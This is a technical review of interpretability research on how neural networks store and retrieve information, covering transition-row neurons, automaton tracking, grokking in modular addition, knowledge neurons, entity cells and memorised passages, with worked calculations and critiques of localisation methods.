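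The circuit also shows that the search leaves out a neuron's inputs. Each row belongs to a combination of chain and current state, which reach the block as separate vectors. If a neuron's output weights match the row for state 3 in chain 2, that match doesn't show which of the two vectors makes the neuron fire.

A neuron could respond to a specific combination of chain and state, as the key-value view predicts. Suppose its input weights give +2 when the task vector indicates chain 2 and −2 otherwise, and +2 when the current state is 3 and −2 otherwise. The sum is 4 if both conditions hold, 0 if only one does, and −4 if neither does. The nonlinear function leaves 4 almost unchanged and turns 0 and −4 into zero or nearly zero, so the neuron fires only for the row for state 3 in chain 2.

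Neurons that respond to only the chain or only the current state could also have output weights that resemble a row. A neuron that fires throughout chain 2 might favour the states that are common in that chain, and one that fires for state 3 in every chain might favour whatever usually follows state 3 in the training set. But the block cannot produce the stored rows from such neurons alone, so at least some neurons have to respond to combinations of chain and state. Without them, the block would add one set of logits for the chain and another for the state, and switching chains would shift the logits in the same way for every current state. In the three-state example, switching from the sticky chain to the first chain makes Y more likely after X (from 0.2 to 0.7) but less likely after Y (from 0.6 to 0.2).

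A neuron need not respond to exactly one combination. With 4 chains, the last block has enough neurons for several per row. With 64 chains, there are more rows than neurons, so neurons have to contribute to several rows. This fits the result that matches to training rows were clear with 4 chains and weak with 64. Park and colleagues found that activity in memorising networks was concentrated in far fewer neurons than in generalising ones.

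In a network that uses an induction head, the last MLP block instead receives an estimate of the next-state distribution and turns it into logits, whichever chain produced the sequence. This doesn't require its neurons to match the rows of particular training chains, and with 2,048 chains they matched training rows hardly better than unseen ones.

The patching experiment suggests a direct test of a matched neuron. A researcher can change the task vector and the current state independently and record the neuron's activation each time. For a neuron that matches the row for state 3 in chain 2, the possible roles predict different results:

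| Task vector from | Current state | Fires if it encodes the row | Fires if it encodes the chain | Fires if it encodes the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain 2 | Another state | No | Yes | No |
| Another chain | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Another chain | Another state | No | No | No |

Gibson and colleagues patched the whole task vector and measured the network's predictions, not the activations of single neurons. Their results show that the last MLP block as a whole behaves like a table with two inputs, but they don't show whether its neurons correspond to individual entries. That probably depends on how many entries the network has to store.

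## Neurons that encode transitions of a rule

The rows of a random transition matrix are independent, so learning one row does not help a network predict another. Other transition tables follow a rule that links their entries. A network that has learned such a rule may still contain neurons that respond to particular transitions, so finding these neurons does not by itself show that the network has memorised the table.

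### Tracking the state of an automaton

A finite state automaton moves among a fixed set of states, like a Markov chain, but the current state and an input together determine the next state. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to track automata with 60 states and 60 inputs. One automaton adds the input to the state modulo 60, starting again from 0 after 59, so input 20 moves it from state 45 to state 5. Most of the analysis uses a harder rule, in which the states and inputs are the 60 even permutations of five objects, and the next state is the result of applying one permutation after the other.

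The main model has the design and size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. It receives the whole list of inputs and then writes the state after each one, which is a form of chain of thought. At each step it needs only the state it has just written and the next input.

Without these written states, a transformer may not represent single transitions. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can combine transitions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes far fewer layers than there are steps. In the paper's experiments, shallow transformers learned shortcuts of this general kind, but these often failed on unfamiliar data, including longer sequences.

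To find the components that matter, Zhang and colleagues patched whole MLP blocks and attention heads with activations from another sequence. The first MLP block mattered at the position of the next input, and the late blocks mattered at the position of the last written state. The last MLP block alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit.

### Sorting neurons by the transitions that activate them

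There are 3,600 pairs of state and input, and exactly 60 of them lead to each next state. Comparing output distributions with target rows, as Park and colleagues did, would reveal little here because every target puts all its probability on one state. Zhang and colleagues therefore used activations as well:

1. Record the neuron's activation for all 3,600 pairs.
2. For each pair, calculate the logit that the neuron's output weights give to the correct next state.
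3. Multiply the activation by the logit, and select the 60 pairs with the highest products.
4. Compare this selection with the 60 pairs that lead to each state, and assign the neuron to a state if the F1 score is at least 0.2.

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Because both sets contain 60 pairs, it equals the share of selected pairs that lead to the state, so at least 12 of a neuron's 60 selected pairs must do so. A random selection would contain one such pair on average, which gives a score of 0.017.

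The procedure assigned 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP block to a state, 79.6% in the block before it and 38.7% in the one before that. In the last block, 15.5% of neurons had a perfect score. Each of these neurons maps 60 different transitions to one state, and several neurons can map to the same state.

However, the chance score of 0.017 is too low a baseline, because the procedure can pick the best of 60 states. Even a random selection typically contains about four pairs that lead to the same state, which gives a score of 0.07. A more serious problem is that the products in step 3 include the output weights. A neuron that fired equally for all 3,600 pairs would get a perfect score, because its highest products would be for the 60 pairs that lead to the state with its largest output weight.

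Another result makes it unlikely that most of the matches arose this way. Zhang and colleagues found that 79.7% of the most active neurons in the last block were assigned to the correct next state. If firing were unrelated to the assigned state, the share would be about 1 in 60. Only 25.3% of the neurons assigned to a state were among the most active at any one step, which suggests that different steps use different neurons.

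### New sequences made of familiar transitions

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the model generalises to new mixes of inputs. They divided the 60 permutations into groups of 16, 20 and 24, and trained the model on sequences that each used inputs from only one group. The model then perfectly tracked sequences that mixed inputs from different groups.

They also inserted errors into the written states. An error in an earlier state made almost no difference. When the most recent state was wrong, accuracy fell to 1.7%, as one would expect if the model applies the next input to the last written state. Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%.

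In another test, they left some intermediate states out of the training sequences. Simple classifiers could then decode the next three states from the residual stream, with later states appearing in later layers. Suppressing the first of these states almost eliminated the second, so the model seems to apply one transition after another across its layers.

A model trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs correctly tracked 98.3% of sequences with 21 inputs, 52.7% with 23 and none with 30. The transitions are the same at every length, so attention may be failing to find the right input in longer sequences.

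These tests show that the model did not memorise whole sequences, because ten inputs allow 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, of them. But a model that had stored all 3,600 transitions one by one could still pass the test with mixed inputs, because the training data for that test included every transition. The researchers also never ablated the matched neurons, so the evidence that these neurons cause the predictions is indirect.

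### Addition as rotation

Experiments on modular addition do withhold transitions from training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. If the first number is the current state and the second is the input, this is an automaton with 113 states. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested on the rest. The network soon fitted the training pairs but generalised to the others only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

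The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k. The attention and MLP blocks combine the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b. The output weights then give each possible answer c the logit

Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. Every cosine equals 1 if c is the correct answer. Adding 113 to a sum rotates it by a whole number of turns, so the network does not need a separate step to take the remainder.

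The network relied on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough, because at frequency 14, for example, an answer off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's. With all five at equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores only 1.40.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 had activations that each closely followed waves of a single frequency, and each neuron's output weights formed a wave of the same frequency across the 113 answers. A neuron with frequency 14 raises the scores of about 14 evenly spaced answers at once. It contributes to the whole addition table and does not match any single transition.

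*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such imprecise neurons produce a precise answer. In a two-layer network, each neuron adds a wave that peaks at the correct sum, plus error terms that depend on where its own wave starts. When there are enough neurons and their starting points are evenly spread, most of the errors cancel. In the idealised version, only two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the correct one.

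Zhang and colleagues also report neurons that match single end states for addition modulo 60, so two studies of nearly the same rule found different kinds of neurons, possibly because their models differ in depth. The last block of a 12-layer model may only have to output an answer that earlier layers have mostly computed, whereas a one-layer network has only one MLP block for the whole calculation.

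### Restricted and excluded loss

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could measure it separately from whatever else the network had learned. They calculated the logits for all 12,769 pairs and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves. This gives two measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's error when only the waves for sums at the key frequencies remain, along with a constant. It is low if the rotation mechanism can solve the task by itself.
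- Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. It is low if the network can still recall those pairs without the mechanism.

This separation works because a memorised table has no regular pattern across the pairs. Its contribution is therefore spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them leaves most of it intact.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
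|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore develops the general mechanism thousands of epochs before its test accuracy improves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised solution, whose noise interferes with the general solution on new pairs. At the end of training, removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the error by 70%.

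Both measures depend on knowing the final mechanism, including its frequencies, so they cannot reveal an unknown rule. Nanda and colleagues also note that the measures are specific to small networks on this task.

### Why the rule replaces the table

In Park and colleagues' networks, long training often restored memorisation because stored matrices predicted the training chains better than counting did. In modular addition, both the table and the rule can fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so something other than fit must determine which one the network uses. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this factor is weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

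A circuit is efficient if it can produce large logits with small weights. Large logits make correct predictions more confident, which reduces the loss, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Training therefore gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn.

The account predicts that the rule becomes more efficient than a memorised table once the training set passes some critical size. Each additional pair needs a new entry in the table, which requires larger weights, whereas the rule already covers the new pair. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough correct answers to learn the rule. The weights needed for a given logit grew with the dataset in the first group and stayed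 about the same in the second, although both varied considerably between random starts.

A more surprising prediction is that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, which the researchers call "ungrokking". They trained networks on all pairs and then continued training on a subset. When the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. This critical size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. Near it, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. At least 6 of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs did end with partial generalisation.

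Later work supports the importance of dataset size. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked and found that the time to generalisation depended more steeply on the share of pairs used for training than on any other factor in the formula. Each doubling of weight decay also reduced the time by about 36%. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured a threshold in data coverage in a network with only 12,000 weights and linked it to the critical dataset size. But more data does not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. Networks in those experiments generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one in the available training time.

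Grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked without weight decay while their weights kept growing. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) helps explain why weight decay often seems necessary. Without it, rounding errors in the softmax can reduce the learning signal from many training examples to zero and stop grokking partway through.

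*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that lost their ability to generalise after about ten million steps, although the dataset had not changed. Circuit efficiency does not predict this, but its main assumption is weight decay, which these networks lacked. Circuit efficiency therefore still explains well why dataset size matters when there is weight decay, but it does not fully explain grokking in general.

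Learning speeds do not yet fill the gap. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested a race between memorisation and generalisation like the one Gibson and colleagues proposed for Markov chains. When weight decay varied, the point where the measured times for the two processes crossed did not improve predictions of when grokking would appear.

### Withheld transitions and ablation

Researchers can distinguish a lookup table from a rule by leaving some transitions out of training and testing the network on them, because only a rule covers transitions the network hasn't seen.

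Researchers who withhold transitions to test for memorisation should withhold both orders of each pair. He and colleagues found that a network that had only memorised its training pairs was also correct on the same pairs in reverse order, because their architecture adds the two numbers' vectors before processing them, so 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are the same input. They trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. With a random split, such a network could answer about 72% of the withheld pairs correctly without having learned to add. Researchers should also keep enough transitions for every state and input, since withholding too many could push the training set below the critical size and cause the memorisation they are trying to detect.

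Ablation is needed to show which neurons produce good performance on withheld transitions, because the performance alone does not identify them. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes "fake grokking", in which a network's test performance improves late in training without the expected circuit.

In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues combined the two tests for modular addition. They trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, a network could memorise the wrong answers and still get nearly all withheld pairs right. The researchers then ranked the neurons by how closely their weights followed a single wave. Removing the least wave-like neurons first reduced accuracy on the wrong training answers but left accuracy on withheld pairs high. Removing the most wave-like neurons first had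 the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that different neurons held the rule and the memorised exceptions.

The memorising and generalising circuits sometimes overlap. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with a different nonlinear function on data in which up to 80% of the answers were wrong. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights restored nearly perfect accuracy on withheld pairs, while the remaining frequencies mainly held the wrong answers. Separating whole neurons worked less well, because the rule and the exceptions shared many of them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that, in a task with an intermediate reasoning step, removing the intermediate result also harmed recall of memorised wrong answers, so these answers partly depended on the general circuit.

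The same approach could determine what the automaton neurons do. Researchers could withhold 360 of the 3,600 transitions from training, about 6 of the 60 that lead to each state. They would then train the network, match neurons to a state using only the training transitions, and ablate those neurons.

| Withheld transitions before ablation | Effect of ablation | Most likely role of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
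| Wrong | Trained transitions to that state fail | They hold entries of a lookup table |
| Right | Trained and withheld transitions to that state fail | They are part of the rule's circuit |
| Right | Only trained transitions to that state fail | They hold memorised entries alongside a rule |
| Right | Little changes | Other neurons can do the same work |

A neuron in the last block could be part of the rule's circuit without computing the rule, because any circuit that predicts a state must raise that state's logit, and the neuron may do only that. Researchers could check whether the neuron fires for the withheld transitions, then trace which earlier components activate it.

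## From transition rows to facts in language models

A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" resembles a small network that recalls the row for state X. But researchers can't compare the language model's output with a true row, because the true next-word probabilities in ordinary text are unknown. They know only that "Dublin" is correct, so they track the probability the model gives it.

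This makes a match much less informative. If the target distribution puts all its probability on the correct answer, KL(target ‖ output) reduces to −ln p(answer). A component that gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.5 is 0.69 nats from the target, whether it spreads the other half over the whole vocabulary or puts it all on "London". Few unrelated distributions come close to a transition row for ten states, because the row has nine free numbers. For a fact, the match depends only on the answer's probability, which a neuron can raise for reasons that have little to do with the fact, such as by promoting the names of all European capitals.

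Most studies describe a fact as an entity (a named person, place or thing), a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so a neuron that matters for only one wording, such as "Ireland's capital city is", may encode the phrase rather than the fact. Researchers therefore select neurons by their behaviour across many prompts rather than by how closely their output weights resemble a target.

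### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that encode single facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They used a version with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and ranked the neurons at the position of the blank with a method called integrated gradients.

Let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the researchers fix one neuron's activation at w, and let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation. The neuron's attribution score is

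Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(α w̄) dα,

where P′ is the slope of P and α moves the activation from zero to its normal value. The slope at the normal activation alone can be misleading. Suppose P(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(2−w)) and w̄ = 6. The answer's probability is then 0.98, and the curve is almost flat, so multiplying the slope by the activation gives only 0.11. Integrating over the whole path gives P(6) − P(0), or 0.86. In practice, Dai and colleagues averaged the slope at 20 points along the path.

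If only one neuron is scaled at a time, its exact score equals the probability lost by setting it to zero, which is an ablation. But scoring 36,864 neurons separately on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million slope calculations per fact, too many for a search that averaged 13.3 seconds. The researchers must therefore have scaled many neurons together, in which case a neuron's score is its share of a joint effect and can differ from the effect of removing it alone.

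To filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, they combined several prompts:

1. Write differently worded prompts for the same fact.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that most of the prompts have in common.

The study covered 27,738 facts with about nine prompts each and found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. This average is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the third step for each relation until the average was between two and five.

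The stronger evidence comes from changing these neurons' activations. For comparison, Dai and colleagues applied the same filter to neurons ranked by activation alone.

| Neurons ranked by | Change in the answer's probability after setting them to zero | Change after doubling them |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, so on average a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 or rise to about 0.79. A handful of neurons clearly influences the answer, but most of its probability remains without them, so other components must also contribute.

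Dai and colleagues also checked when the neurons fire, which Park and colleagues did not do for transition rows. They collected web texts that they had not used in the search. The average activation was 0.485 on texts that mention both the entity and the answer, with the answer hidden. It was 0.019 on texts that mention only the entity, with random words hidden, and −0.018 on randomly chosen texts. For Ireland and Dublin, the neurons were most active on sentences about Dublin as the capital and least active on sentences that merely place it in Ireland.

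Some of these neurons are shared between facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons for Ireland's capital may therefore respond to questions about capitals in general.

In a last experiment, the researchers tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the output weights of the knowledge neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. This confirms that the knowledge neurons fire when the model answers the question. It is weaker evidence that they stored the old answer, because adding such a large multiple of the new answer's embedding to the output weights of any strongly active neuron could promote that answer.

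### How much the wording matters

Different wordings of a question can lead to different neurons. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, measured this with 7,849 facts, each phrased in several ways in seven languages. For each neuron, they calculated the attribution score for every wording and combined the results into

s = α₁ · mean − α₂ · standard deviation,

where α₁ and α₂ are adjustable weights. Suppose both weights are 1 and a neuron scores 0.9 for one wording and 0.1 for three others. Its mean is 0.30 and its standard deviation 0.35, so s is about −0.05. A neuron that scores 0.25 for all four wordings has a lower mean but an s of 0.25, and therefore ranks higher. Cao and colleagues then combined the scores from different languages in the same way.

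They repeated the search with a single wording per fact in four multilingual models. Suppressing or amplifying the neurons found this way had 83% to 87% of the effect achieved with the full method. Paraphrases therefore help, but one wording is enough to find neurons that produce most of the effect.

The editing experiment gives reason for caution about how specific the neurons are. Setting the output weights of a fact's neurons to zero left only 7% to 10% of predictions on unrelated facts unchanged, depending on the model. Erasing random neurons left even fewer unchanged. If these figures are right, the edit damaged far more than the one fact, and a lower probability for the correct answer is not enough to show that a neuron encodes the fact.

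### Entity cells

The neurons a search can find depend on what its prompts have in common. Paraphrases of one fact share both the entity and the relation. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, kept the entity fixed but varied the relation, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They call a neuron that responds to one entity across such prompts an entity cell. The name follows the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single person.

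The method uses activations at the last token of the entity's name and does not consider the answer at all. Some neurons are always more active than others, so the researchers first standardise each activation a with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 generic prompts:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then score each neuron over the prompts about one entity:

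S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The neuron with the highest score in the whole model is the candidate cell for that entity. A neuron with z-values of 9 and 11 on two prompts has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a score of 100.

This score can favour consistency too much. A neuron with z-values of 2.00 and 2.02 scores about 404, although it responds only a fifth as strongly. Among more than half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal values by chance, especially with few prompts. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts per entity can make results for individual entities unstable.

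They searched for the cells of 200 popular entities, mainly countries, cities, famous people and well-known films. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in the first six. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers. The two results are compatible because Dai and colleagues searched at the blank, where BERT produces the answer, while this search was at the entity's name, where a model first has to work out which entity the text is about.

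Most of the candidates seem to be stable. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search in a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, they found the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. The neuron for Barack Obama also stayed the same under most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris stayed the same across several writing systems. They conclude that these neurons respond to an entity's identity rather than to a particular string of characters.

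Their list of cells includes some exceptions. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a cell, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search reads activations at the end of the name. The neuron may respond to that word, or to a place connected with both entities. A search for cells that distinguish entities should include such pairs as controls.

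### Suppressing and activating a cell

Yona and colleagues tested whether recall depends on a cell by multiplying its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. At −3, a normalised measure of recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this suppression check, meaning that recall fell substantially for the matching entity and the model otherwise kept working.

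A factor of −3 is a stronger intervention than ablation because it removes the cell's contribution and also adds three times that contribution in the opposite direction. The result shows that this intervention on the cell can disrupt recall of one entity and leave another intact, but the model might still answer correctly if the cell were only ablated.

The researchers then tested whether activating a cell is enough to restore recall. They replaced the entity's name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average internal vector of many entities. On top of this, they set one cell to

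m + α(v − m),

where m is the cell's value in the average vector and v is its value when the name is present. A question counted as answered if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

| Intervention at X | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Average entity vector only | 1.8% |
| Average vector and the cell of a different entity | 1.8% |
| Average vector and the matching cell | 63.3% |

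The difference between the last two lines is impressive because both interventions activate a single cell and only the matching one works. The 131 cells that passed suppression had 262 questions between them, but the percentages cover only the 109 that the model had answered correctly with the name present. That selection is reasonable for testing recall, since a cell cannot restore an answer the model never gives, but it means that 63.3% is not a success rate for entities in general.

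Yona and colleagues also chose the strength α separately for each entity, from nine values between 1 and 200. They warn that this makes the result optimistic. Trying several strengths gives each cell several chances to succeed, just as trying several scales makes a transition row easier to match. Using one fixed strength for all entities would be a better test, and a wrong cell should be tested at as many strengths as the matching one.

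The effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the results for it and four models from other families. Here an entity passes the injection test if the intervention restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and does clearly better than both controls.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Entities that also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
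| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also reduced recall of the control entity. So although candidate cells are easy to find in many models, single cells with a strong and specific effect may be common in only some of them. The entities also appear very often in training text, and a model may not have a separate neuron for less common ones such as a village or a minor author.

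### A head that attends to rare words

A memorised passage is harder to localise than a fact, because the model has to produce dozens of tokens in the right order. Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if the model, given the opening, reproduces the next part exactly when always picking the most likely token.

By this standard, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* that GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model, had memorised 442 of 13,450 passages from its training data. Each passage had a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation. They then replaced the tokens of each opening one at a time. In one passage, changing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation reduced the exact match by 45 tokens, so a few distinctive words can determine whether the model reproduces a passage.

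To find the weights involved, Stoehr and colleagues calculated how sensitive the prediction of each passage was to each weight. For memorised passages, more of this sensitivity was in the lower layers. They also looked for weights that would disrupt memorised passages without changing others. Attention head 2 in layer 1 (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block) stood out. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with the token's frequency rank, so the head attended mostly to rare tokens.

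Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine the rare words of a passage into a signature and use it to look up the rest. The head would then help identify the passage, much as attention in the memorising Markov networks helps identify the chain. This is still a hypothesis, since the correlation shows what the head attends to but not how later layers use that information.

Retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the highest sensitivity removed the memorised continuations at least as well as retraining all the weights, and affected other passages less. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work. But activation patching pointed to different components from the sensitivity analysis, and the researchers conclude that memorisation involves many layers.

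Newer work supports the role of the lower layers. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved checkpoints. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting passages, and changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers, removed memorised passages from the final model. The exact-match criterion also proved fragile. When the researchers repeated the test on passages sampled from an existing list of memorised ones, between 10% and 20% failed. The model got only a small fraction of tokens wrong, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers and programs.

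Larger models may not have one decisive head. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed heads that three models did not need for a standard language test. In GPT-2-XL, removing 729 of 1,200 heads reduced the number of reproduced passages from 5,540 to 473, while predictions on the test text improved slightly. Choosing heads with a different test gave a different set, but removing those heads also suppressed memorised passages. Across all models and tests, the number of reproduced passages fell by 44% to 94%.

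Removing the same number of random heads from GPT-2-XL left only 330 passages that it could still recall, but also ruined its general predictions. Many kinds of damage apparently disrupt exact recall of a long passage, so a fall in recall is weak evidence of where the passage is stored. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

### Starting a passage and continuing it

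To reproduce a memorised passage, a model must at least begin it when other continuations are plausible, and then continue it without diverging. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched for a separate circuit for each task, also in GPT-Neo 125M.

They began with 4,047 perfectly reproduced passages from Wikipedia and shortened each opening until the model left the memorised text. This gave them prompts at the point where a single token decides between the two paths. They then built two kinds of pairs:

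- To study starting, they paired such a prompt with a similar text that the model had not memorised, but after which it would choose the token needed to start the memorised passage.
- To study continuing, they added one token to the same prompt. In one version it was the memorised token, and in the other it was the token the model preferred. For example, a sentence calling someone a Polish weightlifter could end there, as in the memorised text, or go on with "who".

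The researchers scored every connection between components by how much patching it from one member of the pair into the other would change the result. They approximated these scores with a version of integrated gradients, then kept the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 85% of the effect of patching the whole model. The table gives the share of this full effect that each circuit reproduced on its own task and on the other one, with 1 meaning all of it.

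| Circuit | Connections | Effect on its own task | Effect on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 141 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Continuing | 14 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Continuing, larger version | 78 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

The starting circuit works for both starting and continuing a memorised passage. Patching it during a memorised passage reduced the share of correct memorised tokens from 97% to 13%. The continuing circuits work much less well for starting. Size explains some of the difference, but even a continuing circuit with 141 connections reached only 0.73. Starting a passage therefore seems to need components that continuing does not.

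Interrupting a passage was much easier than restoring it. On web text, patching the 14 connections reduced the share of memorised tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%, but patching in the other direction raised it only from 5.2% to 23.8%. In most cases, the interruption stopped the model from continuing the passage without moving it to the intended alternative. The model chose the token from the alternative path only 18% of the time, compared with 82% when the researchers patched everything.

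Lasy and colleagues are themselves sceptical of a circuit with 14 connections. It performed well with the specially constructed pairs, but when they used zeros or averages instead, the model produced almost none of the expected tokens. The circuit may contain a few critical connections but omit much of the mechanism. The study used only one small model.

### Access and storage

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a model may memorise a passage using a small "trigger" circuit, which starts the recall, and stored information spread through the model. Disrupting the trigger would then stop the recall without erasing the text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which studies how attention contributes to different kinds of memorisation, similarly describes a memorised paragraph as distributed over many triggers and entangled with general language abilities.

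The same distinction applies to facts. A unit gives access to information if its activity allows the rest of the model to retrieve it, and stores information if its own weights determine the content of the answer. In the memorising Markov networks, the task vector gives access to a chain, while the weights of the second MLP block store its transition probabilities.

Entity cells seem to provide access to facts more than they store them. Activating the Obama cell helps the model answer a question about his spouse, but the question has to supply the relation, and later layers have to turn the entity and the relation into a name. Yona and colleagues therefore call the cells "access points" to facts stored in many other components.

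Knowledge neurons are harder to classify. They are close to the output, and changing their output weights can change the answer. But a neuron that raises the logit for "Dublin" after earlier layers have identified it as the answer would also pass the suppression test. Some researchers dispute whether such tests, or causal tracing (activation patching applied to facts), can locate stored information.

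Several experiments could help to separate the two roles. The table shows what they should find in the simplest cases.

| Experiment | If the unit gives access to an entity | If the unit stores one fact about it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the unit and ask about the entity's other facts | The model loses those facts too | The model keeps them |
| Activate the unit without the entity's name and vary the relation | The answer changes with the relation | Only the stored fact becomes easier to recall |
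| Train the model to give a new answer, then restore the unit's old output weights | The new answer remains | The old answer returns |

The entity-cell experiments partly cover the first two lines, but they used only two questions per entity. Dai and colleagues grouped facts by relation, so their results do not show whether suppressing the neurons for Ireland's capital also affects the model's answers about Ireland's language or currency. The last experiment tests storage most directly, because it changes what the unit writes without changing when it fires. However, later training may put the new answer in different weights from those that held the old one, so even if the new answer survives, the old one could still have been stored in the unit.

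## Do localisation methods find where information is stored?

Manipulating knowledge neurons and entity cells can change a model's answers, but this does not prove that the model stores the facts there. Since 2023, several groups have tested the localisation methods by planting sentences in known weights, comparing the results of searches with those of edits, rewording questions and replacing whole layers. Most methods were good at finding components that matter for an answer, but much worse at finding a set that serves only one fact and stays the same when the wording changes.

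### Four properties to test

Suppose a search picks out five neurons as the location of the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. Researchers can test four properties of these neurons:

| Property | Test | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the neurons and ask for Ireland's capital | The model relies on them for this answer |
| Sufficiency | Activate them where the model would not otherwise answer "Dublin" | They can bring about the answer, given what the rest of the model supplies |
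| Specificity | Ablate them and ask about other facts | Their effect is limited to this fact |
| Stability | Repeat the search with other wordings | They belong to the fact and not to one way of asking |

Ablating one set of neurons at a time can make important neurons look unimportant. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact. Suppose the logit for "Dublin" is 6 higher than that of its only rival, and two sets of neurons each contribute 4 to this lead. The model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.998. Removing either set alone only lowers the probability to 0.88, but removing both lowers it to 0.12.

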